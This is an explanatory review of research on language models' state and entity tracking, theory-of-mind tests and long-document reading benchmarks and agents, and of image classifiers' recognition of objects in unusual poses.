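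These theorems depend on how precisely the model stores numbers. The TC⁰ result allows the precision to grow slowly with the length of the text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reviews proofs that under one common form of fixed precision, a single pass can handle only fixed values at unlimited length. The theorems concern whether any setting of the model's weights gives the right answer for every input, however long, and do not predict how often a trained model will misread a fifty-sentence story.

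For ordinary stories, the wording of the updates matters as much as the length. Merrill and colleagues point out that the best-known test of state tracking, which names the object in each move, is not among the hardest problems in NC¹. Their own example is among the hardest: five people each have a coin, all but one of the coins are dimes, and the people trade with each other. Few novels contain hundreds of trades that leave the object unnamed, so the theorems do not show that a transformer cannot follow a novel in one pass.

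### Objects in boxes and objects in stories

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the best-known test in 2023. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to give the final contents of each box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports results separately by the number of operations that affected the box. A model can copy the answer for an unaffected box from the first description, so an average over all boxes would hide failures on the others. In the 2023 tests, models trained only on text failed even with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on a great deal of computer code, was the first to succeed.

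Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that the boxes were too much like a logic puzzle, so they wrote short stories instead for *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. In a typical story, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then looks out of the window. The reader is then asked where the key is. Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

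When people typed the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object in one place to 65.0% with three objects moving among three places. When they chose between two options, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, stayed close to 100% throughout. The much smaller Pythia 410M matched people at telling which of two continuations fitted the story. Replacing the objects with nonsense words or unlikely things changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they were not guessing from where keys and photos usually go.

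People had to remember the story under time pressure, while the models could attend to all of it as they answered, which favours the models. But Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50%, which raised the human average. More importantly, every move simply replaces the object's previous location with a new one. In every example story in the paper, the last sentence that names the object gives its final location, so a system could copy the place from that sentence without tracking anything else. The models' scores do show that they could follow ordinary moves through several sentences, contrary to the old argument that machines could not.

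Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the drop in human accuracy to the complexity of the situation rather than the length of the story, because accuracy did not depend significantly on how recently the story had mentioned the object. But the more complex stories were also longer, so the experiment separates complexity from recency better than from length.

### How models hold a situation

A model can answer correctly by keeping track as it reads or by working out the answer only when the question comes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these happens inside models solving the box task. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal vectors. If CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model, had kept a full record of the boxes, a probe should have been able to read every object's location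 just before the model answered. For objects mentioned in the text, the probe was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. A probe that only had to tell whether an object was in the box being asked about was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers information about a box when asked about it, rather than updating a situation model sentence by sentence. A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the low score does not prove that the full record is missing. But their explanation led to a testable prediction. They had found that when someone removes an object from a box, the model appears to mark the object as removed without marking which box it came from. That works in the original test, where no two boxes hold the same kind of object. It should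 fail if Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill and someone removes the one in Box 0.

When asked what was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left out the pill 56% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 27% of the time. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark from the model's internal vectors, the pill reappeared in the answer in almost three quarters of these cases. In another test, the text removed a peach from one box and then put it in a different one. The smaller model left out the peach in 62% of cases, but the larger one did so in only 1%. These models answered without chain of thought and are well behind current systems, but the results still show how a model can score well on a test using a method that fails when the situation changes slightly.

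### Long series of updates

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a benchmark that generates sequences of 8 to 64,000 updates. Each sequence with swaps has three other versions, which replace the swaps with relative changes, overwrites or repetitions of the original value. All four have the same number of variables and the same number of updates in the same positions, so if length alone were the problem, a model should have similar trouble with all of them.

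Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from September 2026, did well on fixed values and overwrites. Their accuracy fell with sequence length only on relative changes and swaps, where each new value depends on earlier ones, and reached chance level somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

One reason is that an overwrite wipes out earlier mistakes. If a reader loses track of the key but then reads that it was put in the drawer, the mistake no longer matters. Swaps and relative changes carry the mistake forward. Chain of thought lets a model write out enough steps, but it can still get some of them wrong. A model that writes out every step and gets each one right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, and a less than 1% chance of completing 5,000.

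The four models failed on relative changes as well as on swaps, even though the same paper proves that an idealised transformer can track relative changes of any length in one pass. Nobody could follow thousands of swaps in their head either, so the failures are not evidence that models are worse at this than unaided human readers. A short computer program can do the task without error, so a system that can run code can easily avoid the problem.

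It is less clear how often such updates come up outside tests. In a set of short Python programs, the paper found many where changing a value at almost any step could alter the final output, and many others where this was true of very few steps. It does not establish how common such dependence is in other kinds of text.

Even in short problems, the kind of change a model has to track can affect its accuracy. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on tracking people who either moved a number of places along a line or swapped positions. Weaker models were more accurate on the moves. They tended to add up the changes to one person's position, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This works for moves, which can be added in any order, but not for swaps, because each person's new position depends on where the other person was. Adding more people did not lower accuracy,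 partly because the questions were then more often about people who had not moved.

Unfamiliar wording also causes failures. In StateBench, small models trained only to continue text did much better when a sequence followed the format of a common long-context test than when the same sequence described changes to named spreadsheet cells. The smallest models, with 275 million parameters, were almost perfect on fixed values in the test format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format.

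### What the characters know

Some stories require a reader to track beliefs as well as facts. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, because she doesn't know about the move. The reader has to keep one record of where the marble is and another of where Sally thinks it is, and stop updating the second when she leaves. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces such tests to child psychology in the 1980s, and AI researchers have since turned them into many benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want.

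*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises the dispute over whether language models can separate what someone believes from what is true. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief tests about as often as young children, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text. Tomer Ullman then showed that the models' performance collapsed after small alterations that would not trouble a person. One such alteration might make the box transparent, so that Sally can see the marble as soon as she returns. The stories were only a few sentences long, so length cannot explain the failures. The usual interpretation is that the models relied on shortcuts, such as a test's resemblance to a well-known story.

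That conclusion concerns models from 2023. According to the same summary, a 2026 study of 41 openly available models found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models trained to reason before answering are more robust to changes in the test. Its comparison of benchmark scores is weaker evidence for the newest models because it uses another paper's results for slightly older ones, as rerunning the benchmarks cost too much.

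*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models now often pass short Sally–Anne stories but still score below people on harder tests, which add longer chains of events, more characters and dialogue. The paper introduces a tool that parses the story and tracks its state for the model. Scores rose substantially with this help, which suggests that many of the models' errors on these tests came from losing track of events rather than from trouble reasoning about beliefs.

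## Using a whole document or book

Suppose a company has a 300-page staff handbook. An employee can find the notice period in one sentence on page 212. A manager counting how many of the company's twelve offices pay a travel allowance needs one fact from each of twelve chapters, and missing any of them can make the count wrong. Suppose also that a footnote on page 14 limits all allowances to people with a year's service. Anyone answering a new employee's question about an allowance has to apply that limit hundreds of pages later, where the text doesn't mention it.

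Using a long document can require finding a stated fact, combining scattered facts, or continuing to apply a rule or exception, and a system can do one of these without being able to do the others. Several leading models have context windows of a million tokens, enough to hold three or four long novels, but fitting the text in the window doesn't ensure that a model can do any of these things with it.

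### Needles in haystacks

The best-known test of long inputs is the needle-in-a-haystack test. A tester inserts a sentence such as "The code for the blue door is 4172" into a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for the code, then repeats this with the sentence in other positions and in longer texts. Leading models now score close to 100% on the standard versions.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, point out that the answer in this test sits in one small stretch of the input, so a model that finds it does not need the rest. The needle is also easy to spot. Some early versions filled the haystack with phrases like "The grass is green", and a question about the blue door repeats the needle's words, so a system can succeed by matching words, as the systems that Jia and Liang fooled had done. Newer versions surround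 the needle with text that is similar in meaning, but the answer is usually still in one place.

A needle test is like the question about the notice period in the handbook. It doesn't show whether a model could count the offices that pay an allowance, which requires working out that there are twelve facts to find and noticing if one is missing. It shows even less about whether a model would use the footnote about a year's service to answer "Can Ana, who joined in March, claim for her train ticket?" The question and the footnote have no words in common, so the model has to realise without any hint that the footnote matters.

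AI systems can score far higher on retrieval from very long inputs than on other tasks with long inputs. *SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ∞BENCH, a collection of tests with very long inputs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 99.2% on the retrieval tasks and 43.6% on the text tasks, which use real documents such as novels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97.6% and 46.5%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 97.0% and 71.1%. The text tasks are harder in several ways, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the effect of length. But the three models were within about two points of each other on retrieval and up to 27.5 points apart on the text tasks, so a retrieval score is a poor guide to performance on the text tasks.

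### Why longer texts are harder

Two simple calculations show how length and the number of facts can each cause errors. Both leave out a great deal.

The first concerns the weights that attention gives to tokens. The model computes them from a score for each token with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose one token matters in a text of N tokens, and its score is 8 higher than that of every other token. Its weight is

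w = e⁸ / (e⁸ + N − 1)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the token gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only about 3% among 100,000. Researchers call this attention dilution, and Zhang and colleagues identify it as a weakness of models that read everything at once.

A real model has many layers, each with several attention operations, and training can widen the gap between scores. Raising the relevant token's advantage from 8 to 12.6 would restore its 75% weight at 100,000 tokens. Even a 3% weight may be enough if the contributions of the other tokens largely cancel out. But the calculation can also be too optimistic, because it wrongly assumes that all the other tokens have equal scores. If eight of them scored as high as the relevant one, its weight would fall to about 11% even among 1,000 tokens. A few tokens that closely resemble the relevant one can therefore reduce its weight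 more than thousands of irrelevant tokens.

If an answer depends on 12 facts, and a model has a 95% chance of finding each one independently of the others, it has about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of finding all of them. To find all 12 in 95% of cases, it would have to find each one 99.6% of the time.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads one badly formatted table will probably misread the next, while it may miss nothing in a clearly written document. If errors cluster, the chance of finding everything is higher than 54%, though it can't exceed 95%. Documents also repeat important facts, and a model may be able to go back and check. But the calculation assumes that a model with all 12 facts will combine them correctly and won't add a thirteenth that doesn't belong.

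*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses tasks about professional documents, with a grader that checks each answer against a list of criteria, about 11 on average. On 100 of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met 82.6% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 30.7% of the tasks, which shows how errors compound. If each task had 11 criteria and the errors were independent, the model would have met every criterion on only about 12% of the tasks. The actual rate was higher because errors clustered in the same tasks.

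### Texts full of near misses

Jain and Velingker's own test, PredicateLongBench, requires a model to check a whole input rather than find one conspicuous item. In the basic version, a program generates a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (about 128,000 tokens). The model has to find the one place where five strings in a row are in alphabetical order. The program breaks up any other such run that arises by chance.

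The program can also add eight near misses, each a run of five strings that is in order except for two neighbouring strings in the middle, which are swapped. It either scatters them through the list or puts them close to the correct run. In another version, it divides the list into 20 sublists and places an ordered run across every boundary between them, but under the instructions, only a run within one sublist counts. The table shows how often three models succeeded on 100 lists of each kind, with reasoning set to high.

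| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Near misses close to the ordered run | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run that lies within one sublist | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Attention dilution alone can't explain this pattern, because the softmax calculation doesn't depend on where the competing tokens are, and here their position made almost all the difference. Jain and Velingker speculate that a cluster of near misses forms a distinctive region, which the model can find and then examine closely, but that when the near misses are scattered, it has to examine the whole list with the same care.

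The sublist version is most like the footnote in the handbook. A model has to reject 19 runs that look right but are disqualified by a rule stated once. The best score was 10%.

These scores reflect how long the models could work as much as what they could do. Jain and Velingker limited the output, including the reasoning, to 16,000 tokens, and models failed mainly because they ran out. When GPT-5.4 was allowed 128,000 tokens, its score on the basic version rose from 62% to 92%. It also improved on harder versions, but still scored lower on them than on the basic one. When the strings were shortened so that 60,000 of them fitted into the same number of tokens, it scored 10% even with the larger limit. Jain and Velingker also raised the limit to 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 on a few lists where it had run out, but it either ran out again or wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined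 to answer.

Jain and Velingker designed the variations to be hard, but did not choose the lists by looking at what models got wrong. Scattered near misses mattered much less when the lists consisted of words from real documents. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. As with thousands of swaps, a person would struggle with such a list but a short program would not, so the test is better evidence about exhaustive checking than about reading.

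### Reports, dialogues and novels

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison on natural documents, tested 46 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,500 questions about English and Chinese documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The average scores were above 80 for retrieving passages and for putting events in order, but 57.7 for aggregation, such as sorting a large set of documents into categories and giving each category's share. They were below 49 for consistency tasks, which include finding contradictions, finding passages that break a given rule, and tracking commitments in a long dialogue.

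The scores don't reliably rank the three demands of the handbook, because the scoring differs from task to task. For putting events in order, a model gets credit for each pair of events in the right order, and a random order gets half the pairs right on average. A score of 80 therefore corresponds to knowing about 60% of the pairs and guessing the rest, and that 60% is only slightly above the 57.7 for aggregation. For finding contradictions, a model that picks passages at random would score close to zero.

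Chen and colleagues also make a fairer comparison. Within each kind of task, some questions depend on one part of the document and others on the whole of it, and the two are mostly scored the same way. The models they compared scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that depend on the whole document. Combining distant passages makes a task harder, but by much less than the difference between 80 and 49 suggests.

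The selection of questions also lowered the scores. Five of the strongest models drafted the questions, and human annotators favoured drafts that at least one of the five had answered wrongly. The effect was small because the other four may have answered correctly.

Most models did worse on longer documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall score, fell only slightly, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. MiniMax-Text-01 accepts up to 4 million tokens but scored only 45.0 overall, lower than many models that accept far fewer.

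Novels are closer to what people usually mean by reading. *SAGASCALE* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 of them, averaging more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. A language model wrote questions from matching passages in each book and plot summaries on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. Another model checked the answers by searching the web. The models being tested had only the novel.

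Since models have often seen famous novels and their summaries in training, Du and colleagues asked four strong models every question without the book and removed any question that at least one model answered correctly. Unlike ordinary failure selection, this removes questions that models can answer from memory, not those they can answer by reading. This and the other checks cut the set from 11,584 questions to 1,124. In a later check without the books, no model scored above 11.7%.

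With the whole book in its context window, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy stayed stable in books of up to a million tokens. The highest possible score was probably around 95%, since Du and colleagues found mistakes in 5 of the 100 questions they checked by hand. The questions were based on plot summaries, which favour important events, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model follows small details. It still contradicts the claim that machines cannot follow more than a sentence or so. GPT-4.1 scored 72.1%, but its accuracy declined in longer books, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.6%.

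The same experiment told models to put their final answer in a box, a simple instruction that language models normally follow without trouble and that requires no reasoning about the novel. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 nearly always followed it, but OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to when the input was long. Better wording might have prevented these failures, and all these models date from 2024 or 2025.

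### Professional documents

Contracts, manuals and financial reports contain more definitions and exceptions than novels do, and models have done much worse on them. Mehta and colleagues studied tasks that experts in ten fields, including law, engineering and healthcare, had based on their own recent work. The median document was 27 pages long, and the longest was 873. About 71% of the tasks needed at least two steps of reasoning, and 12% needed ten or more. In the tasks Mehta and colleagues reviewed, each step depended on the one before. To answer a question about wiring, for example, a reader has to use a machine's serial number to choose the right diagram before tracing a wire on it.

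| | Passed on the first try | Passed at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.5% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 33.9% |

About a third of these tasks depend mainly on charts, drawings or maps, so some of the failures come from misreading pictures rather than text. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 30.7% comes from GDP.pdf, a separate public benchmark of 100 tasks, each of which at least two leading models had already failed. The 38.5% comes from the wider collection and is a better guide to work of this kind, although the collection is not a random sample of what professionals ask.

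Common errors on GDP.pdf include ignoring footnotes and exclusions, using figures that the document later replaces, reading the wrong row of a table, and misreading charts. Mehta and colleagues interpret these errors as a failure to keep track of a question's scope across a long document. This explanation fits the errors with footnotes and replaced figures, but a system can misread a row or chart just as easily on a single page.

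Kimi K2.7, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made some clear errors of scope. Asked about the parts of a machine with six seaming stations, it treated one station as the whole machine. Further training greatly improved the model's results without changing its basic design. After Mehta and colleagues trained it on 1,465 tasks from the collection, the share of GDP.pdf tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 24.5%. On the 19 tasks with more than 128,000 tokens of input, the share rose from 10.5% to 30.3%.

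Kimi's results before training also show that length does not determine difficulty. It passed none of the 12 tasks with the shortest inputs and about 31% of the 16 tasks in the next group, whose inputs were between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The groups are too small for exact comparisons, but the results show no steady decline as documents get longer.

*XL-DocBench* (2026) uses much longer documents, with a median of 211 pages and a maximum of 2,303 for questions that span several related reports. Language models proposed the questions, and 194 human experts checked the answers and marked the pages that support them. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 39.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 37.3% when they read the extracted text in one pass. The best system, which used GPT-5.4 to search the documents, scored 44.0%.

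These scores are lower than they would have been on all 2,104 questions the experts approved, because the designers removed 585 of them, mainly for being too easy. Even if the best system had answered all 585 correctly, it would have scored about 60% on the full set, so removing them can account for only part of the errors.

The hardest questions required keeping a list of candidates, such as ranking items, checking that a list covers everything, or finding what is in one set but not in another. No system scored above 36.4% on any of these three types. The best score was 51.1% for aggregation, 55.2% for recalculating a result under a changed assumption, and 49.2% for compliance questions, which include special cases and exceptions. In this benchmark, systems had more trouble making sure they had left nothing out, as with the twelve offices in the handbook, than handling exceptions.

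None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, so the scores do not measure the best systems available since then.

### Reading in parts

A system does not have to take in a whole document at once. In retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the text into chunks, finds those most similar to the question, and gives only these to the model. Du and colleagues tried this on their novels, using the three most similar chunks of 512 tokens each. All the models, whatever their ability, scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, because a model can't make up for a passage it wasn't given.

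An agent can search several times and use what it finds to decide what to look for next. When Du and colleagues let the models make up to eight searches, the best score rose to 64.8%, and 72.6% of the questions that no model had solved with a single search were solved by at least one. Models that could make good use of the whole book still scored higher when they read all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6% by searching and 79.6% by reading the whole book.

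That result depends on how good the search method is. Zhang and colleagues built an agent called SCOUT that can search for a word, skim a section or read a passage closely. When it finds something relevant, it writes a short note and records where in the text the information came from. It also checks its notes against the question to see what is missing. It writes its final answer from the notes alone, because the record of its searches would contain a lot of irrelevant text.

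On LooGLE-v2, a benchmark that requires combining widely separated information, SCOUT scored 78.7% using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model scored 42.5% without SCOUT, and Gemini 3 Pro, reading the text directly, scored 68.5%. SCOUT used about 30,000 tokens per question, compared with 274,000 for Gemini 3 Pro, and its accuracy stayed nearly flat as the available text grew from 64,000 to over a million tokens. When SCOUT answered from its full search record instead of its notes, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 70.5%.

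Some other agents did worse than direct reading. Two earlier ones, ReadAgent and GraphReader, scored 27.7% and 31.6% on LooGLE-v2 with the same underlying model. They summarise a document or turn it into a graph before searching it, and Zhang and colleagues argue that any detail lost at that stage is hard to recover. In *XL-DocBench*, GPT-5.4 scored 37.3% in one pass, 44.0% with an agent called SimpleDoc, and 35.0% and 32.2% with two other agents.

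Reading in parts lets a model work with documents longer than its context window, saves tokens and keeps out most irrelevant text. It can also make the model less likely to recognise that a document does not contain the answer. GPT-5.4 handled 70.6% of the unanswerable questions in *XL-DocBench* correctly when it read the text directly, but only 22.0% with the agent MDocAgent, apparently because partly relevant pages led it to answer anyway. A system that always declined to answer would get all of these questions right, so high scores on them can be misleading. GPT-5.2 scored 88.3% on them when reading page images, but only 22.9% overall.

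Search works best when the answer depends on a small part of the document. Zhang and colleagues designed SCOUT on that assumption and say they have not tested it on documents where most of the text is relevant. On the text tasks in ∞BENCH, SCOUT scored 63.9%, below the 71.1% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved by reading directly. Searching also doesn't stop errors from compounding, since an agent that needs twelve facts can still miss one. The footnote on page 14 is even harder to catch. An agent that looks up "travel" and "train ticket" may find the right allowance but miss the footnote, unless it also checks for general conditions that apply to the whole handbook.

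## Recognising familiar objects in unusual poses

A person who knows what buses look like can recognise one lying on its side after a crash. For a long time, image-recognition networks often could not, even when they almost never missed an upright bus. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 models matched people on a controlled test of this, while two competing models did at best slightly better than guessing. There appear to be no published scores on a test of this kind for the leading models of 2026, so the evidence about them is indirect.

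An object's canonical pose is the orientation in which people usually see and photograph it, such as a chair standing on its legs. Viewpoint-invariant recognition means naming an object correctly whatever its pose. Nobody can do this for every view, because some views hide the features needed to identify the object. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) gives the examples of a jeep seen from below, which could be any sort of car, and a hammerhead shark whose head is out of sight. A fair test of an AI system therefore has to show people the same images.

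### Turning a photograph and turning an object

An in-plane rotation turns an object like a clock hand, around the line between the camera and the object, so the same surfaces stay in view. An out-of-plane rotation turns it around any other axis, for example by tipping a bus forward until its roof faces the camera. This brings some surfaces into view and hides others.

Suppose x is a point's position across the picture, y its height in the picture and z its depth. Leaving perspective aside, an in-plane rotation by an angle θ moves the point to

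x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ  and  y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

A photograph gives x and y for every visible point, so software can produce the turned picture from the original. Turning the object around its vertical axis instead gives

x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ  and  y′ = y

Now the new position depends on z, which an ordinary photograph does not record. If a bus is 2.5 metres wide and 12 metres long, a photograph from the front shows only its width. After a quarter turn, x′ = z, and the length of the bus runs across the picture. Its side windows were not visible in the first photograph, so rearranging the pixels could not produce them.

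This limits a common training technique called data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of their training images. They can easily flip or turn a photograph. For a symmetrical object such as a car, a mirrored view from the left may even pass for a view from the right. But flipping or turning the photograph won't show the network the underside of the car. As Abbas and Deny explain, new 3D views require either a huge number of photographs of objects in unusual poses or a very large collection of good 3D models, and developers had neither.

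Ordinary photographs show few unusual poses, because people photograph chairs standing up, from about eye level, in rooms where chairs belong. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) describes the objects in standard image collections as appearing in "stereotypical rotations" against typical backgrounds. According to *Spatial457* (2025), object orientations are unbalanced even in collections made for studying 3D pose. A network tested on the same kind of photographs it was trained on can score very well without learning what most objects look like from most directions.

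### How often classifiers failed

The best-known figure comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), in which Alcorn, Li and colleagues report that image classifiers such as Google's Inception-v3 get 97% of an object's "pose space" wrong. They rendered realistic 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 other street objects, such as traffic lights, against a plain background. They then showed the images to Inception-v3, which gives each image one label from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In common views, it labelled 83% of the images correctly, slightly more than it managed on real ImageNet photographs. In random poses, it was right about 3% of the time for the median object, which is the basis for the 97% figure.

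Turning the object by 8 to 10 degrees was enough to produce a wrong label for some images that had been labelled correctly. Across all the random poses, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. More than 99% of the misleading poses that Alcorn and colleagues found for Inception-v3 also misled two other classifiers trained on ImageNet, which suggests that the shared training photographs are the cause. Adding misleading poses to the training data did not help much. The retrained networks still did badly on other objects of the same kinds, such as a different bus from the one in the added images.

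Rotation alone did not cause the 97% error rate. The random poses also varied the object's position and its distance from the camera. Correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera, so many of the errors must have involved objects that looked small. Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how often people could identify the same images, although many of the examples they show are easy to recognise.

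Abbas and Deny separated these effects in tests of 38 networks. They took 17 objects that a standard classifier recognised reliably when upright, and turned each around one axis at a time without changing its distance. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 14.5 points for the best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, to 45.5 for the worst. When they turned the objects around all three axes at once and also made them smaller, the drops ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points.

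For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for each separate change predicted the combined effect. A network that recognises 80% of turned objects and 70% of shrunken ones would recognise about 56% of objects that are both. Real photographs can combine many such changes, including poor light and partly hidden objects, so a network with a modest weakness to each could still fail often.

The same experiments support the argument about data augmentation. Noisy Student's training included rotated photographs, and it performed very well when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole image. It did less well when they rotated only the object, and it also had trouble with out-of-plane rotations. All the networks did worst on out-of-plane rotations of 90 degrees, where the best network mistook a tank for a shield and a cannon for a harp.

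More training data helped. The most accurate networks had trained on at least 300 million images, compared with about a million for the weaker ones. The problem was also much smaller in videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy on these was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs, and four networks did almost equally well on both. But the videos leave out many of the difficult views, because people walking around a chair rarely film it from below.

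### ObjectNet and its critics

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs taken under experimental controls. Crowdworkers photographed objects in their own homes, following randomly varied instructions on which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to hold the camera. ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of objects, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The newer classifiers did better on both collections, but the gap remained large.

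The workers changed rotation, viewpoint and background together, so this figure does not isolate the loss caused by pose. Clutter may also have contributed. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, so if a hammer is lying among cups on a kitchen table, the label "cup" is marked wrong even though the picture contains cups.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, tested this explanation. He drew a box around the intended object in each of the 18,574 images from the shared categories and gave six classifiers only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than with the whole image. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

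The original code was not available, and Borji's scores on whole images were lower than those Barbu and colleagues had published. Measured against the published scores, using boxes recovered only 10 to 15 points. Borji estimated that even if boxes added 30 points to the published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Pose would not account for all of that gap, because he also found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hands holding them, and pictures that people could hardly identify.

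In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues called the cluttered background "a major reason" for errors on ObjectNet. They made 324 versions of each image by zooming in and out at nine positions, and counted a classifier as successful if it got any version right. By this measure, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, rose from 36% to 77%. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions, rose from 66% to 93%.

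This way of counting is even more generous than pass@3, because 324 guesses are enough to try all 113 labels. A smaller set of 36 versions allows a better comparison, because 36 different guesses would include the right label only 32% of the time. On that set, ResNet-50 scored 70% and CLIP scored 90%, so most of their success was not luck.

But these figures depend on someone else choosing the right zoom. When Taesiri and colleagues used random zooms to adjust a version of ResNet-50 to each image, without specifying the best zoom, its accuracy rose only from 35.9% to 38.9%. Clutter explains much of the loss on ObjectNet, but recognising an object in a real room also involves finding it, which people do by moving their eyes.

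Taesiri and colleagues also found that objects in ObjectNet tend to be in the middle of the picture, so enlarging the centre improves many classifiers' scores. A network may therefore score higher because it has become better at locating objects, without becoming better at recognising them in unusual poses. ObjectNet provides good evidence that older classifiers depended on typical photographs, but it is a poor measure of how much an unusual pose alone reduces accuracy.

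### People and machines on the same turned objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, removed the background and added the missing human baseline. They found 3D models for 51 kinds of objects and generated 180 random rotations of each. To help select the images, they used a version of EfficientNet, the most robust network in Abbas and Deny's study. For each object, they kept an upright view, a turned view that EfficientNet recognised, and a turned view that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six objects, so the final set had 147 images instead of 153.

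Each question offered two labels, and the wrong one came from EfficientNet's predictions. The human participants were 24 students in Finland. In one part of the experiment, half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering pattern then replaced the image to interrupt further processing. In the other part, they could look for as long as they liked. The researchers gave the same questions to five networks that handle only images and to seven models that handle images and text.

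| | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
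| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With two options, guessing scores 50% on average, so the low scores look better than they are. Correcting for guessing turns a score of 67.1% into a recognition rate of about 34% for the turned objects, GPT-4o's 84.8% into about 70%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.5% into 25%. The correction is rough because Ollikka and colleagues chose wrong labels that a network was prone to give. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, though any reply other than the two labels also counted as an error.

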